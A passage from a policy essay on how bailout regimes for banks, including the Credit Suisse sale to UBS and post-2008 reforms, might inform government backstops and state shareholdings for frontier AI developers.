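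| If both fail, the government rescues | Developers use different methods | Developers use the same method |
|---|---|---|
| Both | $9 billion | Nothing |
| Only the safer one | $9.5 billion | $5 billion |

If the government rescues both developers, either can eliminate its expected loss by copying its rival's method, and safety work earns it nothing. If the government rescues only the safer one, a joint failure leaves each with an even chance of ruin. Suppose a developer could spend $1 billion to become clearly the safer one without changing its own chance of failing. Its expected loss would fall from $5 billion to zero and its rival's would double to $10 billion, so the rival has the same reason to spend, and the two no longer share an interest in failing together.

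Copying still saves $4.5 billion in this example, down from $9 billion. *Too-Many-To-Fail and the Design of Bailout Regimes* (Wagner and Zeng, 2024) proposes a way to remove the remaining incentive. The government would assign banks to two groups before they invest, and each group would qualify for rescue only when the investment designated for it failed. A bank in the second group would gain nothing by copying the first group. If officials can't openly favour some banks, two regulators could each look after one group. To apply this to AI, officials would have to know which technical methods were likely to fail together, which is much harder to tell than whether two banks both lend on property.

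### Ranking five developers

Philippon and Wang rank banks by financial results. There is no comparable measure of a developer's safety, and the incentive to spend on safety weakens quickly as the ranking becomes less accurate. Suppose officials could identify the safer of the two developers only 60 percent of the time. Spending $1 billion on safety would then raise a developer's chance of rescue from 50 to 60 percent and cut its expected loss by $1 billion. If officials were any less accurate, the spending would cost the developer more than it saved.

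Officials could rank developers by the damage they had caused, which is easier to measure, but a careful company can rank badly through bad luck. A ranking also gives developers a reason to keep safety methods to themselves, since publishing one could help a rival overtake them. The government could limit this by giving credit for published research.

Having only five companies has mixed effects. Dávila and Walther (2017), in *Does Size Matter?*, found that large banks borrow more than small ones because they know their own choices affect the government's rescue policy. Every frontier developer is large in this sense. On the other hand, the scheme in *Let the Worst One Fail* works best when survivors can take over a failed company's customers, and AI developers with spare computing power could do that faster than most banks. The scheme works badly if one company's failure would drag down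 the rest. Officials would then always save that company first, and it could take risks freely, unless officials could stop the rescue money from flowing on to others. OpenAI's many contracts with chipmakers and data-centre builders could put it in that position.

Limited liability is another constraint, because a ruined company has nothing more to lose. Philippon and Wang therefore favour more loss-absorbing debt and contracts that let a failed bank take back its executives' pay. They also find that a government with more money to spend can create better incentives because it can reward good performers more, contrary to the usual view that a rich government encourages recklessness.

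A rough version could still work for AI, because officials would need to identify only the worst developer. A company that had broken its safety conditions, or whose model had caused the disaster, would be an obvious candidate. The ranking should decide which owners keep their companies but not which victims get paid, because the worst developer's victims need compensation as much as other victims do.

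### What bank reforms had achieved by 2021

After 2008, governments gave regulators powers to close large banks and made those banks issue debt that could absorb losses. The Financial Stability Board (FSB 2021) concluded that these reforms had made banks safer and easier to close, and that investors found the reforms credible. But few banks had gone through the new closure procedures, so the FSB relied mostly on indirect evidence, such as bond prices. The start of the COVID-19 pandemic was a poor test of whether governments would let a bank fail, because enormous public support helped banks get through it.

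The consultation draft, FSB's *Evaluation of the effects of too-big-to-fail reforms* (2020), found that investors treated debt issued by banks' parent companies as riskier than their subsidiaries' debt, as they would if they expected the parent's lenders to bear losses. It also found that rating agencies in several countries had stopped assuming that the state would rescue banks. But large banks' borrowing advantage, which had shrunk since 2012, was still at least as big as before the crisis. Only three systemically important banks had gone through resolution, and governments were still supporting smaller banks. In *Twelve Years after the Financial Crisis*, Hellwig (2021) argued that the draft took too narrow a view of what shareholders' capital does and insisted that the too-big-to-fail problem remained.

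### Credit Suisse

In March 2023, Switzerland had to decide whether to use its new powers on Credit Suisse, a global bank. Customers had pulled large sums out of the bank in October 2022 and were doing so again. According to the FSB's 2023 review, the Swiss regulator had a bail-in ready to carry out on Sunday, March 19. It would have wiped out the shareholders and turned more than 50 billion francs of debt into capital. The bank would have reopened on Monday with capital of about 44 percent of its risk-weighted assets, far more than banks normally hold.

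The government arranged a sale to UBS instead. It issued an emergency decree that stopped both banks' shareholders from voting on the deal. It also agreed to cover up to 9 billion francs of losses on certain Credit Suisse assets once UBS had borne the first 5 billion. Shareholders normally lose everything before bondholders lose anything, but Credit Suisse's shareholders received 3 billion francs of UBS shares while holders of 16 billion francs of the bank's riskiest bonds got nothing.

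Swiss officials feared that a bail-in would spread panic in markets already unsettled by American bank failures, and they doubted that customers would trust the bank afterwards. The finance minister, Karin Keller-Sutter, did not want Switzerland to be the first country to close a global bank, according to BusinessLive's *Switzerland was right to back Credit Suisse rescue plan, report notes* (2023). The FSB considers its framework sound because it gave the Swiss a workable alternative, which is a generous reading. The plan may have strengthened the government's bargaining position with UBS, since the regulator says it would have carried out the plan if the sale had fallen through, but a government gains less bargaining power from a fallback that its officials are afraid to use.

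The Parliamentary Investigation Committee's *Conduct of federal authorities in the context of the Credit Suisse crisis* (2024) found that Switzerland had been lenient with its large banks long before the crisis. From about 2015 the government made concessions to keep them competitive, over the objections of the regulator and the central bank. Both wanted a public source of emergency cash for failing banks by 2018, but the government did not settle its main features until 2022. In 2017 the regulator also let Credit Suisse's parent company use an accounting adjustment that later added about 15 billion francs to its reported capital. Without it, the parent's capital ratio would have been 5 percent in the third quarter of 2022, well below the minimum. The government welcomed the committee's view that the sale to UBS was better than the alternatives.

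Imposing losses in an emergency also led to years of litigation. A court later cancelled the bond write-down (Clancy and Wilkes, *UBS and the legal labyrinth of Credit Suisse’s AT1 debt*, 2025), and that case was still open in October 2026 (Bilanz, *Bundesgericht stützt Streichung der CS-Boni*, 2026). That month, in a related case, the Federal Supreme Court upheld the government's decision to cut or cancel bonuses for Credit Suisse's top three levels of management (*Bonuses for Former CS Executives Were Rightly Cut*, 2026).

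The sale left Switzerland with a single global bank, which is harder to replace than either of the two it had before. UBS still wins concessions, and in September 2026 a parliamentary commission backed letting it use convertible debt to support its foreign units, according to Swissinfo's *UBS scores interim win on capital buffer rules* (2026). Selling one failed AI developer to another would have a similar effect. In the earlier example, losing one of four developers would cost the government $4 billion, compared with $3 billion for one of five, so each survivor's premium would fall from $4.5 billion to $4 billion. Selling the failed company's models and computers to several buyers, or to a newcomer, would reduce this effect.

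Credit Suisse and the three American regional banks that failed in spring 2023 had more than $1 trillion of assets between them, according to BIS's *Lessons from the 2023 banking turmoil* (2026), and their troubles led to extensive public-sector support. But the FSB found that the American authorities had made owners bear losses at all three regional banks, including Silicon Valley Bank. They did this with little advance planning, which suggests that officials' willingness to impose losses matters as much as the plans.

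### When the state owns shares in the companies it insures

A government that took shares in return for cover would have a conflict of interest, because it would insure, regulate and partly own the same companies. It would want fewer disasters because it insured against them, but it would also gain as a shareholder when developers grew quickly, and limited liability would cap its losses on the shares. OpenAI's reported idea of giving the public 5 percent of each leading developer would create a conflict of interest even without a backstop, and a backstop would deepen it.

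The conflict is small when the government sets a premium, because a 5 percent holding bears only a twentieth of the cost. It is much larger when a regulator considers stopping a product, since an order that cut OpenAI's value by 10 percent would cost the public's holding $4.2 billion at March's valuation, and officials might have to defend that loss to voters.

Owning shares in every leading developer would give the government a financial reason to keep out start-ups. If it held shares in only some, it might steer public contracts to those developers. After a disaster, paying victims would reduce the value of the government's shares, so a cap on liability would benefit the state as an owner while harming the people the state was supposed to protect. Under full nationalisation, there would be no private shareholders to take the first loss, and the government would be inspecting its own developers.

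A government could reduce these conflicts by putting non-voting shares in an independent fund and keeping the regulator out of the finance ministry. A legal deadline for selling the shares would also prevent the government from holding them for as many years as Britain held its stake in RBS. But a government can be lenient toward a company it doesn't own. Switzerland had no stake in Credit Suisse when it made concessions to the bank, and wanted only to keep its large banks competitive. A government that hopes its country will lead the world in AI would have the same reason to be lenient.
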